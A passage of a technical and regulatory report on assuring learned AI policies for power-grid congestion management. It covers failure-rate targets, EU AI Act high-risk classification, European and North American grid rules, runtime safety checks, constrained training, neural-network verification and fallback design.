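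Supporters of failure rates point out that the situations a policy meets are partly random, even if its responses are not. The expected number of dangerous actions per year is therefore meaningful for a stated operating envelope and mix of conditions. NCC Group considers it more practical to treat AI failures as random, although it doubts that engineers can model them accurately. The ISO/IEC report in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition accepts failure-rate targets where proof is impossible, as long as developers justify them. It suggests testing rare but serious events more often than they occur in practice. It also warns that the statistics hold only if the test data is similar enough to real operation, and that they give a confidence interval, not a hard upper bound.

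Supporters can also ask what would replace the number. Without a number, a system operator can't judge whether a check that stops 99 of 100 dangerous actions is good enough, or compare the function with the human operators who do the job today. A purely deterministic rule, such as requiring every action to pass an N-1 simulation, can't fully replace it, because the simulation may be wrong and the function may never propose some necessary actions.

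The critics are right that a learned policy's failure rate changes with conditions, but this is a better reason to state those conditions than to abandon the rate. The disagreement largely depends on whether anyone can tell when the grid has moved away from the conditions in which the policy was tested. If a monitor can detect this reliably, a failure rate for the tested conditions is useful for dividing up the risk, and a modest target such as one dangerous proposal a year is at least easier to test than one in 100 years. Without such a monitor, the rate describes only past performance. In either case, the target should apply separately to stressed hours and lapse whenever the developers retrain the policy.

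## Finding out which laws and grid rules apply

A system operator chooses the specification and the failure targets, perhaps with its regulator, but other duties come from the law. In the European Union, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sets many requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, and it takes some work to find out whether a congestion function is one. Older rules on running a grid apply either way.

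### Who and what the AI Act covers

The Act applies only to AI systems, meaning software that infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. Its recitals exclude programs that only execute rules written by people, and official guidance from February 2025 also excludes some established optimisation methods. A learned policy is clearly an AI system. RTE's NAZA controllers may not be, since they optimise over an engineer's model, even though they act without an operator's approval. The Act may therefore regulate a learned policy but not a conventional controller with the same job and authority.

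Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity. The main guide to this point is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May. In early September, the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which lists examples for each sector, still described the guidelines as a draft. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, says the final version is planned for the end of 2026. Even the final version will not bind the courts, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national authorities will start from it, so a system operator that disagrees with it will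 need to document its reasons.

Under the draft, a system falls under point 2 only if its user is a "critical entity", meaning a company that a member state has designated under Directive (EU) 2022/2557 on the resilience of essential services. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to make their first designations. In electricity, they can designate suppliers, producers, transmission and distribution operators, market operators, and companies that offer storage, demand response or aggregation (pooling many small devices and selling their combined flexibility).

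A national transmission operator is almost certain to be designated as a critical entity, so this condition hardly matters for case A, but it could decide case B. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's commentary, points out that the same AI system falls outside the category when the company using it isn't designated. If two neighbouring towns ran identical charger controllers, the Act's requirements could apply only in the town whose distribution company is a critical entity. If an aggregator runs the controller instead of the grid company, the aggregator's own status presumably counts. The vendor may not know which customers are critical entities, since customers don't have to disclose it. The European Commission suggests that a critical entity can demand compliance in its purchase contract without explaining why.

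### What makes something a safety component

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component two months after the draft guidelines appeared. It has been in force since 27 July. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure endangers them. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, determines the intended purpose. According to the regulation's recitals, the old definition was too unclear and risked classifying too many systems as high-risk.

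The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces two new paragraphs in Article 6 that bear directly on congestion management. Paragraph 1a excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things such as performance optimisation, service efficiency and automation. Paragraph 1b brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A system operator therefore can't take an agent out of the category just by describing its purpose as cutting redispatch costs. If a missed action could let a line sag onto a road, paragraph 1b still appears to apply.

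The May draft puts more weight on purpose. For critical infrastructure, the European Commission asks whether the AI system directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and so prevents physical harm to people or damage to property. It lists six functions that count:

- detecting dangerous situations
- detecting a need for maintenance that would be dangerous to neglect
- preventing harm
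- controlling or limiting harm
- mitigating its consequences
- supervising another system that performs a safety function

Tools that only support, inform, organise or optimise don't count. Nor do tools used solely for cybersecurity.

Whether a grid system counts as a safety component solely because its failure could cause harm is less settled than the new Article 6 suggests. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives an example from the draft's treatment of AI built into regulated products. An optimiser that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component because its failure could produce carbon monoxide, even if the manufacturer describes it purely in terms of efficiency. A redispatch optimiser looks much the same. But the draft's chapter on critical infrastructure uses the list of functions instead, and according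 to Mondaq, intended purpose is the main test for Annex III. Where the draft and the amended Act conflict, the Act prevails, and the final guidelines will have to reconcile the two.

Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a redundant or backup system protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. An independent backup therefore counts against high-risk status but does not automatically exempt the system. Human approval carries less weight, because the Commission holds that a person's involvement does not change what the system is for and so cannot by itself take it out of the high-risk category.

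A system whose use is on the list can be exempt only if its provider shows that it does no more than perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions or prepare for someone else's assessment. A program that sorts alarms by substation might qualify. This would be much harder to show for an agent that chooses the remedial action. Dividing the agent into a forecaster, a recommender and a switching program would not help, because the Commission treats AI components that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

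### Where the draft's examples conflict

No electricity example describes an agent that relieves congestion itself, so a system operator has to reason from the closest examples, which do not all support the same conclusion.

The European Commission's examples of high-risk AI include a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. Its examples of AI that is not high-risk include a system that predicts outages and warns the control centre, whose operator can then switch loads. Both systems monitor the grid and alert a person, who decides what to do. The Commission also excludes another anomaly detection system, in which an operator checks the anomalies, because it merely enriches the operator's decision. That reason is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that human involvement does not change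 the classification.

The most plausible way to reconcile these examples is by how much the grid's safe operation depends on each tool. The outage warning is one precaution among several, and the grid can operate safely without it. The high-risk anomaly detector might be the control room's main source of information about a critical function. But the Commission does not state this distinction. Its other reason for excluding the outage warning is that a false warning creates no outage. That reason does not address missed warnings, which are the greater danger if operators have come to rely on the tool and no longer look for the problem themselves.

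The road examples have a similar difficulty, because being inessential counts towards high-risk status in one and against it in the other. A detector of heavy vehicles on weak bridges is high-risk, and the Commission describes it as an additional safeguard that the bridge doesn't need for its normal management. A predictive maintenance tool is not high-risk, partly because the road system can function without it. The two are presumably treated differently because nothing else would detect a heavy lorry in time, whereas the maintenance tool has other safeguards around it.

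Traffic lights are probably the closest comparison for case A. An AI system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, but a traffic-flow tool that analyses the same kind of data without triggering any changes is not. An agent that operates the switches resembles the traffic-light controller, while one that only makes recommendations resembles the traffic-flow tool.

However, bad traffic lights can directly cause a collision, whereas a bad congestion decision may only cut off the supply. The draft is about physical harm and damage. In one of its examples, the Commission leaves out a forecast of grid imbalances because it has no direct link to harm, even though its failure could affect grid stability and the electricity supply. If relays disconnect every overloaded line before it sags too far, a missed action might black out a town without damaging any equipment. A blackout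 can still harm people, such as those who depend on medical devices at home. The Act's recitals give large-scale danger to life and disruption of society as the reasons for regulating critical infrastructure, but the draft does not settle whether harm from a blackout is direct enough.

### Three versions of case A

The agent on the three parallel lines could come in three versions that differ in authority and backup. In each version, a critical entity uses the agent.

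An agent that only recommends switching for the next day, as TenneT's GridOptions tool does, is probably not high-risk, because operators can discard the plan and have hours to find another. This becomes less clear as the recommendations move closer to real time. If 240 MW is flowing and a line trips, an operator with six minutes left may have no practical alternative to the agent's proposal. The agent then supports a decision about grid stability, as the high-risk anomaly detector does, and the operator's formal right to refuse is only a small difference between them.

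If the agent acts on its own but has independent protection as a backup, it is uncertain whether it counts as a safety component. It changes physical flows, as the traffic-light controller does, and keeping lines within their thermal limits looks like "controlling or limiting harm". The protection counts against high-risk status, but only if it covers the failure in question. A runtime check doesn't help when the agent fails to act, so that failure needs another backup, such as relays or an operator with a prepared order to cut generation. A system operator has a fairly good argument that the agent is not a safety component if it runs the lines at 200 MW and uses the agent only to lower costs. The argument is much weaker if it runs them at 240 MW because the agent will respond after a fault.

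The Commission does not define how independent the backup must be. In the earlier calculation, a check that reads the same measurements as the agent prevented far fewer losses than one with its own measurements, so it would be odd for the law to give both the same weight. A learned runtime check would itself be an AI system with a safety function, so it would raise the same problem again, which a conventional simulator avoids.

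If the agent is the only safeguard, it is almost certainly high-risk. With 240 MW on the lines and no other way to respond in time, its failure leaves two lines overloaded, and an overloaded line can sag and start a fire or electrocute someone. The agent therefore meets both parts of the definition. Describing it as an optimiser would not change its classification, since paragraph 1b was written for systems of this kind.

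A company planning to start with recommendations and extend the agent's authority later should therefore classify the version it eventually wants to run. Much of what the Act requires concerns how the developers built and trained the system, and *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a post on the law-firm blog Data Protection Report, warns that the documentation is harder to assemble after development.

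### What high-risk status requires, and from when

Articles 9 to 15 contain the technical requirements. The right-hand column shows how they might apply to case A.

| Article | Requirement in outline | Possible evidence for case A |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life | The hazard analysis, revised after retraining or changes to the grid |
| 10 | Suitable training, validation and test data | A comparison of the simulated days with real ones, including storms and outages |
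| 11 | Technical documentation before the system enters service | A description of the policy, reward, simulator and test results |
| 12 | Automatic logging | Records of what the agent received and did |
| 13 | Instructions for the user | The operating envelope and the situations in which the agent performs poorly |
| 14 | A design that allows effective human oversight | A means for the operator to stop the agent |
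| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Declared error rates, and tests with faulty or manipulated measurements |

None of the articles gives a numerical limit, and the Act does not specify whether one dangerous proposal a year is acceptable. The system operator therefore still has to set and justify a target like the one derived earlier.

The provider must also assess whether the system meets the requirements, declare that it does, attach the CE mark and register the system. For critical infrastructure, Article 43 lets the provider do this assessment itself, so high-risk status does not require an outside examiner. Any independent review of the agent would have to come from the grid regulator, an insurer or the system operator's own policy.

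A system operator that trains its own policy is both provider and deployer, the Act's term for the organisation using a system. One that buys a policy is normally only the deployer, with lighter duties such as assigning competent people to oversee it. But according to Data Protection Report, a company can become a provider by substantially modifying someone else's system, and retraining a purchased policy on the local grid might count as such a modification. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in its first assessment, so the purchase contract should specify who retrains the policy, how often and within what limits.

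These rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The original date was 2 August 2026. One reason for the delay is the lack of harmonised standards. A company that follows these official European standards can presume it complies with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management for providers. Those on matters such as risk management and cybersecurity, which would set out what evidence is sufficient for a grid company, were still in development.

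### What the industry associations want

Eurelectric, the association of European electricity companies, favours a narrow definition of a safety component. A good argument for this is that grid companies use many forecasting and maintenance tools whose errors other safeguards catch, and compiling a full file on each would take engineers away from the few systems that could do serious harm. The July amendment narrowed the definition by excluding pure optimisation and automation. But a still narrower definition, based only on the provider's stated purpose, would miss an agent that a company bought to save money and later came to rely on for security.

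ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, puts more emphasis on safety standards for the sector and on liability rules. General AI standards can't supply the missing details, such as which outages to simulate or how to test a switching sequence. Liability matters because several companies may contribute to one failure. For example, a vendor's AI system might propose a bad action, the operator's check might approve it because of a wrong measurement from a neighbouring operator, and a factory might lose power. The AI Act's technical requirements do not settle who pays in that case. A company that cannot estimate its liability has good reason to keep a person involved in the decision, even where that person adds little safety.

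The two positions are compatible, because a narrow legal definition is easier to defend if good sector standards cover the tools outside it. Europe currently has the narrower definition but not those standards.

### European grid rules that apply in any case

The system operation guideline, Regulation (EU) 2017/1485, is binding despite its name. It requires transmission operators to simulate the outages on a contingency list, stay within their security limits and prepare remedial actions. Articles 21 and 22 list the permitted types of action and the criteria for choosing among them. Operators should prefer effective and economically efficient actions, activate them as close to real time as possible, and consider the risk that the action itself fails. They must also coordinate actions that affect their neighbours.

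These rules apply to the transmission operator however it makes its choices, so they don't prohibit a learned policy. They also don't include a method for showing that such a policy follows the criteria. Even if the reward function includes cost and line loading, a policy trained on it may still make some choices that don't meet the criteria. To check this, the operator would have to compare the policy's actions with the alternatives available at the time.

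Under Article 35 of the guideline, the N-1 criterion does not apply during switching sequences or while the operator prepares and activates remedial actions. This exception is reasonable when a person opens two couplers in quick succession. But the guideline sets no fixed time limit, so an agent that plans sequences of many steps could keep the grid in insecure states for much longer and still describe each one as part of a sequence. The earlier specification for case A is stricter than the law because it requires every intermediate state to be secure.

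Article 61 forbids control-room employees from working unsupervised until their company has trained and certified them. Nothing comparable exists for software, so a company could have to certify the person who supervises an agent but have no equivalent procedure for the agent that makes the decisions.

The guideline is mainly about transmission, so it barely covers case B. Article 13 of the Electricity Regulation, (EU) 2019/943, covers both cases. It requires system operators to redispatch generation and demand response on objective, transparent and non-discriminatory criteria, and limits when they may curtail renewable plants outside the market. This could be a problem for a learned policy. If the case B controller learns that limiting chargers on one street relieves a transformer most reliably, the same residents will give up charging night after night. There may be a sound electrical reason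 for this, but the company must be able to state it, and the fact that the controller learned to do this is not a criterion. The regulation does not specify whether an explanation worked out afterwards would be enough.

The cybersecurity network code, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1366, applies to companies where a cyberattack could disturb cross-border electricity flows. Authorities classify them as "high-impact" or "critical-impact", a separate designation from "critical entity" under the 2022 directive. The companies have to assess their risks, apply minimum or advanced security controls, manage their suppliers and report attacks. The code has no provisions specifically for trained models, so a company has to decide for itself whether the training data, the simulator and the model's weights need the same protection as the control-room software. They probably do, because someone who alters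 the training data can change the agent's behaviour without entering the control room.

### North American rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States. The standards are more specific than the European guideline about who operates the grid. Standard PER-003 requires transmission operators to staff their real-time positions with people who hold a NERC certificate, and NERC's glossary defines a system operator as an individual. An AI agent can't hold the certificate, but a company could let one choose and carry out actions while a certified operator remains on duty. The standard does not specify how much of the decision-making that person must do.

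NERC already has a category for automatic action, the remedial action scheme, which detects predetermined conditions and responds by changing generation, disconnecting load or reconfiguring the grid. Under standard PRC-012, the regional reliability coordinator reviews each scheme before it enters service or undergoes a functional change. In most cases, the grid must still perform acceptably if a single component of the scheme fails. The PRC-012 review is the closest thing in either jurisdiction to an approval procedure for case A, and unlike the AI Act's self-assessment, it involves an outside reviewer.

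However, a learned policy fits the category poorly. A conventional scheme might cut 40 MW of generation whenever a particular line trips, so the reviewer has one condition and one response to examine. A learned policy responds to combinations of measurements that nobody listed in advance, and it is debatable whether those conditions are "predetermined". Each retraining may also count as a functional change and so require a new review. A system operator could reduce both problems by letting the policy choose only from a short list of approved responses to listed outages, but this would remove some of the flexibility that made learning attractive.

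NERC's cybersecurity standards are easier to apply. They cover equipment and software whose failure or misuse could harm the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. This includes an agent that has ten minutes to relieve an overloaded line, so the company must control access to the agent and manage changes to it. The standards do not specify whether new weights count as a software change if the rest of the program stays the same. A cautious company would treat them as one, since the weights determine what the agent does.

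In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. The paper is advisory and does not change the certification rule, create a category for learned policies or set a test for them. NERC's standards cover only the high-voltage grid, not local distribution, so a North American version of case B would depend mostly on state or provincial regulators and on contracts with device owners.

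## Designing the system so that unsafe actions are stopped

Once a system operator has set a limit on dangerous actions, developers have to build a system that stays within it. They can put a runtime check between the learned policy and the grid, which lets an assessor show that the actions carried out passed a stated test. They can also train the policy under safety constraints, but this supports, at best, a claim about the average number of violations in simulation. A third option is to verify the trained network mathematically. Verification can prove a statement about every input in a stated range, but researchers have mostly applied it to networks that set generator output and do not operate switches.

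### A runtime check, step by step

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, describes a check for agents in Grid2Op, the simulator that RTE's competition uses. He models the grid as

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *w*ₜ)

where *s*ₜ is the state of the grid at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the action, and *w*ₜ is everything outside the agent's control, such as a change in wind or a line outage. The loading of line ℓ as a share of its limit is ρ_ℓ, so the grid is within its thermal limits when ρ_ℓ(*s*ₜ) ≤ 1 for every line. The check has four steps:

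1. The policy reads the state *s*ₜ and proposes an action *ã*ₜ.
2. The check simulates one step ahead and predicts the loading of every line, ρ_ℓ(*f*(*s*ₜ, *ã*ₜ)).
3. If the highest predicted loading is at most 1, the system carries out the action. Otherwise the check rejects it.
4. After a rejection, the check searches a short list of actions known to relieve overloads and substitutes the safe one closest to the proposal.

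In symbols, the substitute is

*a*ₜ = argmin ‖*a* − *ã*ₜ‖₀ over all *a* in *A*_safe(*s*ₜ)

Here *A*_safe(*s*ₜ) is the set of actions that pass the simulation, and ‖·‖₀ is the number of control changes by which two actions differ. Suppose the policy proposes opening two couplers, which would overload a line, while opening only one of them is safe. Opening one coupler differs from the proposal by one change, so the check selects it over a redispatch order that shares no changes with the proposal.

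This design appeals to assessors because the safety argument depends on a simulator and a few lines of ordinary code. The policy can therefore be a black box, and retraining it does not invalidate the argument.

However, the appendix to Malik's paper describes a different system. Its threshold is 0.98, its check replaces a blocked action with "do nothing", and the only actions available are doing nothing and disconnecting a single line. Malik probably ran this version, since the appendix is meant to help others reproduce the results. This version doesn't test the replacement, and doing nothing may leave a line overloaded. The paper also still contains an instruction to insert its figures, so its numbers deserve some caution.

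### Malik's results

Each test episode ended when the simulated grid collapsed or after 200 steps, which is just under 17 hours at the five minutes per step usual in these simulations. In the table's two-level policy, the upper level chooses a goal for the grid's topology and the lower level carries it out.

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Actions blocked per episode |
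|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, normal conditions (30 episodes) | Learned policy, no check | 164.3 | 92% | none |
| | Learned policy with check | 187.6 | 89% | not given |
| | Random actions with check | 102.1 | 96% | not given |
| 14 substations, forced line outage (20 episodes) | Learned policy, no check | 50.35 | 121% | none |
| | Learned policy with check | 158.0 | 114% | 23.6 |
| | Two-level policy with check | 200.0 | 85% | 0.25 |
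| Large grid (five episodes by default) | Learned policy, no check | 200.0 | 88% | none |
| | Simple policy with check | 200.0 | 91% | 18.8 |
| | Two-level policy, no check | 200.0 | 98% | none |
| | Two-level policy with check | 200.0 | 87% | 12.4 |

The check helped most after a line outage, when it roughly tripled the learned policy's survival. The difference under normal conditions is less certain because Malik gives only averages. If every collapse happened around step 50, the two averages would mean about seven collapses in 30 episodes without the check and two or three with it.

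The two-level policy survived every outage episode, but the check blocked only one action in every four episodes, so most of the improvement came from a better policy. The large-grid test doesn't distinguish the designs, because every controller reached the cap, including those without a check. The size of that grid is also unclear. Malik gives it 118 buses (connection points in the grid model) in one place and 59 lines in another, but connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines.

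### Is safety an invariant in this design?

Malik claims that the check makes safety a runtime invariant (a property that, once true, stays true), independent of the policy's quality and training. His results don't support this. Under the same check, the grid survived 102.1 steps with random actions and 187.6 with the learned policy, so the outcome depended heavily on the policy. After line outages, average peak loading with the check was 114%, well above the limit the check is supposed to enforce.

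Part of the reason is that the check omits the disturbance *w*ₜ. The grid follows *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *w*ₜ), but the check evaluates *f*(*s*ₜ, *ã*ₜ). If a line trips during the step, the check's prediction is wrong.

Even without a disturbance, passing the check now does not guarantee that a safe action will exist later. Suppose a line is at 88% of its limit and its loading rises by two percentage points per step as evening demand grows. The only remedy is a power station that needs 30 minutes, or six steps, to deliver relief. Waiting passes the one-step check from 88% up to 98%, because the loading one step later never exceeds 100%. Waiting first fails the check when the line reaches 100%, but an order sent then takes effect only when the line would be at 112%, so keeping the line within its limit required sending the order at 88%.

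If Malik's appendix is accurate, his agents faced a worse version of this problem, because every action except waiting disconnected a line and none could reconnect one. Each disconnection could pass the check while the grid grew steadily weaker, which would explain why choosing actions at random gave the shortest survival time.

A true invariant needs what control engineers call a forward-invariant set. This is a set *C* of safe states from which the controller can always stay inside the set:

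for every *s* in *C* there is an action *a* such that *f*(*s*, *a*, *w*) is in *C* for every *w* in *W*

*W* is the list of disturbances the design must withstand. Malik in effect takes *C* to be all states without an overload, but the evening example shows that this set doesn't qualify, because it includes a state at 98% from which no action can keep the grid within the set. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) presents a method for finding forward-invariant sets with an analytical proof in AI-controlled systems. A proof for a transmission grid would have to cover every permitted switch position and a long list of outages.

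An assessor can therefore prove a narrower claim about Malik's design. If the grid model and measurements are right and nothing unexpected happens, an action that passed the check will not overload a line at the next step.

### What a full N-1 check would cost

Malik's check looks only at the lines in service, so it would pass the switching error in the earlier three-line example, which overloads nothing until the next fault. To enforce the N-1 criterion, the check has to repeat the simulation for every outage on the contingency list and reject the action if any line exceeds its limit in any of them. The total time is

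candidate actions × outages × time for one power-flow calculation

The table uses the action lists from *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) and the line counts of the two larger grids from *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The times are based on an assumed one millisecond per power-flow calculation on a single processor, and would be ten times longer at ten milliseconds.

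| Grid | Candidate actions | Single-line outages | Time to check one action | Time to check all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 209 | 20 | 0.02 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 36 substations | 66,978 | 59 | 0.06 seconds | 66 minutes |
| 118 substations | 73,357 | 186 | 0.19 seconds | 3.8 hours |

Checking the policy's own proposal takes little computing time, even on the largest of these grids. Finding a substitute after a rejection takes much more, and this happens mostly when the grid is already in trouble. The calculations don't depend on one another, so 100 processors could cut the 3.8 hours to a little over two minutes. A single processor would take about 95 seconds to check a shortlist of 512 actions. The illustrative specification for case A allows one minute for choosing and checking an action, so a shortlist and a few processors would be enough.

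A full check on Malik's 14-substation grid takes less than half a second, because his 21 actions and 20 lines require only 420 calculations.

Looking further ahead is much harder, because checking every two-step sequence on the 118-substation grid would take about a trillion calculations, or more than 30 years at one millisecond each. Operators can discard most of these sequences with a simplified load flow, as TenneT's GridOptions tool does, but they cannot check them all in real time.

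A more thorough check still depends on the accuracy of its grid model and measurements. Malik's experiments don't test this weakness, because his check simulates each action with the same model that stands in for the real grid. As the earlier risk calculation showed, a fault in information that the policy and the check share can make both fail.

### Safety constraints in training

Instead of blocking bad actions, developers can try to train a policy that rarely proposes them. Zhang and colleagues do this with a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a limit on expected costs to the usual reinforcement-learning objective:

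maximise E[Σ γᵗ *r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ *C*ₜ] ≤ *d*

The safety cost *C*ₜ is a weighted sum of the share of lines that are overloaded and the share of buses whose voltage is outside its limits. The designer chooses the permitted total *d*. Zhang and colleagues replace the hard limits with a cost because a signal of only "allowed" or "forbidden" gives the training algorithm no information about how to improve.

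During training, a second neural network, the safety critic, estimates the future safety cost *Q*_c of each action. The algorithm then penalises the policy by max(0, *Q*_c − ε), where ε is the tolerated cost. A small language model also reviews decisions that received a low reward and suggests alternatives, which the simulator tests before they are added to the training data. The language model is not used after the policy is deployed.

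The resulting policy still overloaded at least one line in 0.817% of steps on the 36-bus grid, compared with 2.486% for a standard learned policy. On the 118-bus grid, the figures were 0.418% and 1.033%. Over a year of five-minute steps, a rate of 0.418% would mean an overloaded line in about 440 steps, or 37 hours. The benchmarks are deliberately difficult, so these rates don't predict how the policy would perform on a real grid, but they are far above a target of one dangerous proposal a year. The 118-bus grid collapsed after 357 steps on average, or about 30 hours.

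It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the constraint. When Zhang and colleagues added their safety critic to an existing method, overloads fell from 0.845% to 0.486% of steps on the larger grid but rose from 1.379% to 1.496% on the smaller one. Moreover, under the published settings, the penalty max(0, *Q*_c − 1) is always zero, because the critic's output *Q*_c lies between 0 and 1 and the tolerated level ε is 1. If those settings are correct, the penalty never changed the policy, and the gains must have come from something else, perhaps the language model's suggestions.

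Even a flawless version would give an assessor only an average over simulated conditions, which, like any failure rate, could hide a cluster of overloads in the worst storms.

Another method that Zhang and colleagues compared had a weakness similar to that of Malik's check. It trained the policy on corrective actions selected for their immediate relief using a one-step simulation. On the 36-bus grid, this method had the lowest overload rate, 0.451%, but the grid survived only half as long as under Zhang and colleagues' own method.

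Constrained training is still worth combining with a runtime check. If the training halves the number of dangerous proposals, it also halves the number that get past the check, provided the check still catches the same fraction of them.

### Verifying the network itself

Testing a network on 5,000 grid situations shows how it behaves in those 5,000. Formal verification instead tries to prove that

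*f*_θ(*x*) is in *F* for every *x* in *X*

where *f*_θ is the trained network, *X* is a continuous range of inputs, such as all demands between 60% and 100% of nominal, and *F* is the set of acceptable outputs.

Many networks consist of simple units that output either zero or their input, whichever is larger. The exact method gives each unit an on-or-off variable and uses an optimiser to find the input that causes the worst violation. Each extra unit can double the number of combinations, so this becomes slow for large networks. Newer tools bound each unit's output between straight lines and pass the bounds from layer to layer, which is fast but imprecise. For example, if the true worst loading is 97% and the calculated bound is 104%, the tool cannot yet prove that loading stays below the 100% limit. It then splits the input range in two and might obtain bounds of 98% and 95%. Both are below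 the limit, which completes the proof.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes α,β-CROWN, a leading tool of this kind, which runs these calculations on graphics processors. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* explains that the tool returns "true", "false" or "unknown" within its time limit. An assessor has to treat "unknown" as a failure to prove safety, even though the network may be safe.

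Verification has reached larger grids over the years, but the verified properties differ. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) began with grids of 9, 14 and 162 buses and neural networks that classify grid states as safe or unsafe, including under the N-1 criterion. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) reached 300 buses with networks that choose generator output. The guaranteed worst-case violations were up to ten times larger than those conventional methods found. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) reached 1,354 buses, the largest grid, but it uses the simplified DC load flow and verifies how close a network's answer is to the cheapest one, not whether it is safe.

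*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) reports verifying all operational constraints under the full AC equations on grids of up to 793 buses. For each constraint, Giraud and colleagues calculated a proven upper bound on how far a neural network could violate it, but they did not prove that the network respects every constraint. On the 793-bus grid, the neural network that predicts all bus voltages could violate a voltage limit by up to 0.35 per unit, or 35% of nominal voltage. The largest violation in 5,000 test cases was 0.05 per unit, so the true worst case lies between the two figures. Giraud and colleagues accept that the bound may need to fall further before operators could widely use such a network.

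The best results are still useful. Including the calculated ceilings in training reduced that voltage figure from 53 per unit, a physically absurd value that shows how loose the bounds can be. On the 57-bus grid, the network was proven never to overload a line within the tested range of demand. For a simpler network that predicts only generator settings, the proven violations fell almost to zero as the range narrowed, so a small operating envelope can make a proof easier.

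Case A would need much more. These networks take demand as their input and assume a fixed grid layout. If an agent opens a coupler, the equations change and the proof no longer applies. An N-1 proof would also have to cover every outage. Giraud and colleagues leave to future work the limits that link one time step to the next, such as how fast a generator can change its output. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to pose questions about behaviour over time for neural controllers in general.

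*Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) examines neural networks that decide which lines to turn off to reduce wildfire risk, on grids of 14, 24 and 118 buses. Its method searches for the demand and fire risk at which these decisions would cut off the most customers, even after the best possible redispatch. For all 12 neural networks, the search found a case with 1.1 to 3.6 times as much lost supply as the worst of 100 random samples. The search took about 30 seconds for the largest network.

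But the search can miss an even worse case. An assessor can use it to reject a network or find scenarios for the test programme, but not to prove the network safe. For switching actions on a grid of realistic size, the safety argument therefore has to rely mostly on the runtime check.

### Designing the fallback

A check can replace an unsafe action only if a safe one is available, and Malik's formula gives no action when *A*_safe is empty. The system should therefore prepare a fallback in advance. At each step, it can store an order, such as a particular redispatch, that has passed an N-1 simulation and that existing control-room equipment can carry out without the policy.

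The check then applies two conditions to every proposal, including a proposal to do nothing. The grid must meet the N-1 criterion after the action, and a stored order must still be able to keep the grid secure if the policy stops responding immediately afterwards. In the evening example, waiting at 86% is acceptable because an order sent one step later, at 88%, takes effect just in time. Waiting at 88% fails the second condition, so the system sends the order then.

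This brings the check closer to a true invariant, but only for the disturbances and lead times in the simulation. If the power station's lead time is 40 minutes instead of the simulated 30, the order comes too late.

For case A, conventional redispatch optimisation is a good source of fallback orders. With the DC load flow and power stations that are already running, the problem is linear, and a solver either finds the cheapest solution or proves that none exists. If none exists, the operator knows to turn to curtailment or another emergency measure. A learned policy can't provide this proof, because a solution may still exist when it proposes nothing useful.

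Case B's fallback can be simpler. In the earlier example, 200 chargers share a transformer with 700 kW to spare, so a stored limit of 3.5 kW each keeps the total within the transformer's capacity. If the designer expects 20 of them to fail to apply the limit and draw their full 7 kW, that leaves 560 kW for the other 180, or about 3.1 kW each.

### The case for using no learned policy

A system operator that has to build a thorough check and a conventional fallback anyway should ask what a learned policy would add. Dogoulis and Cordy tested their learned method against strong alternatives. On the 14-substation grid, a simple program that simulated every available action one step ahead did just as well, and both kept the grid running for the full test week. On 36 substations, the same kind of program earned about 6% more reward than the learned method. On 118 substations, a specialised agent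 built for that grid kept it running for 718 steps on average, compared with 435 for the learned method.

The learned method was faster, at 0.9 milliseconds per step instead of 184 on the 36-substation grid. But each step lasts five minutes, so the time saved matters little on average. Speed matters more when the grid is under stress, because the program then has to simulate thousands of actions, and it would matter more still with a full N-1 check. The comparison covers only five test weeks per grid, and on the largest grid only the specialised agent could act in several places at once. The specialised agent would also need a new list of actions for any other grid, which would take considerable work to produce.

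Optimisation is also easier to assure, because engineers can inspect its model. When a new line enters service, they update that model instead of retraining a policy. Developers may avoid some of the difficulties that functional-safety standards and the AI Act create for learned components. Optimisation still needs a check that uses independent information.

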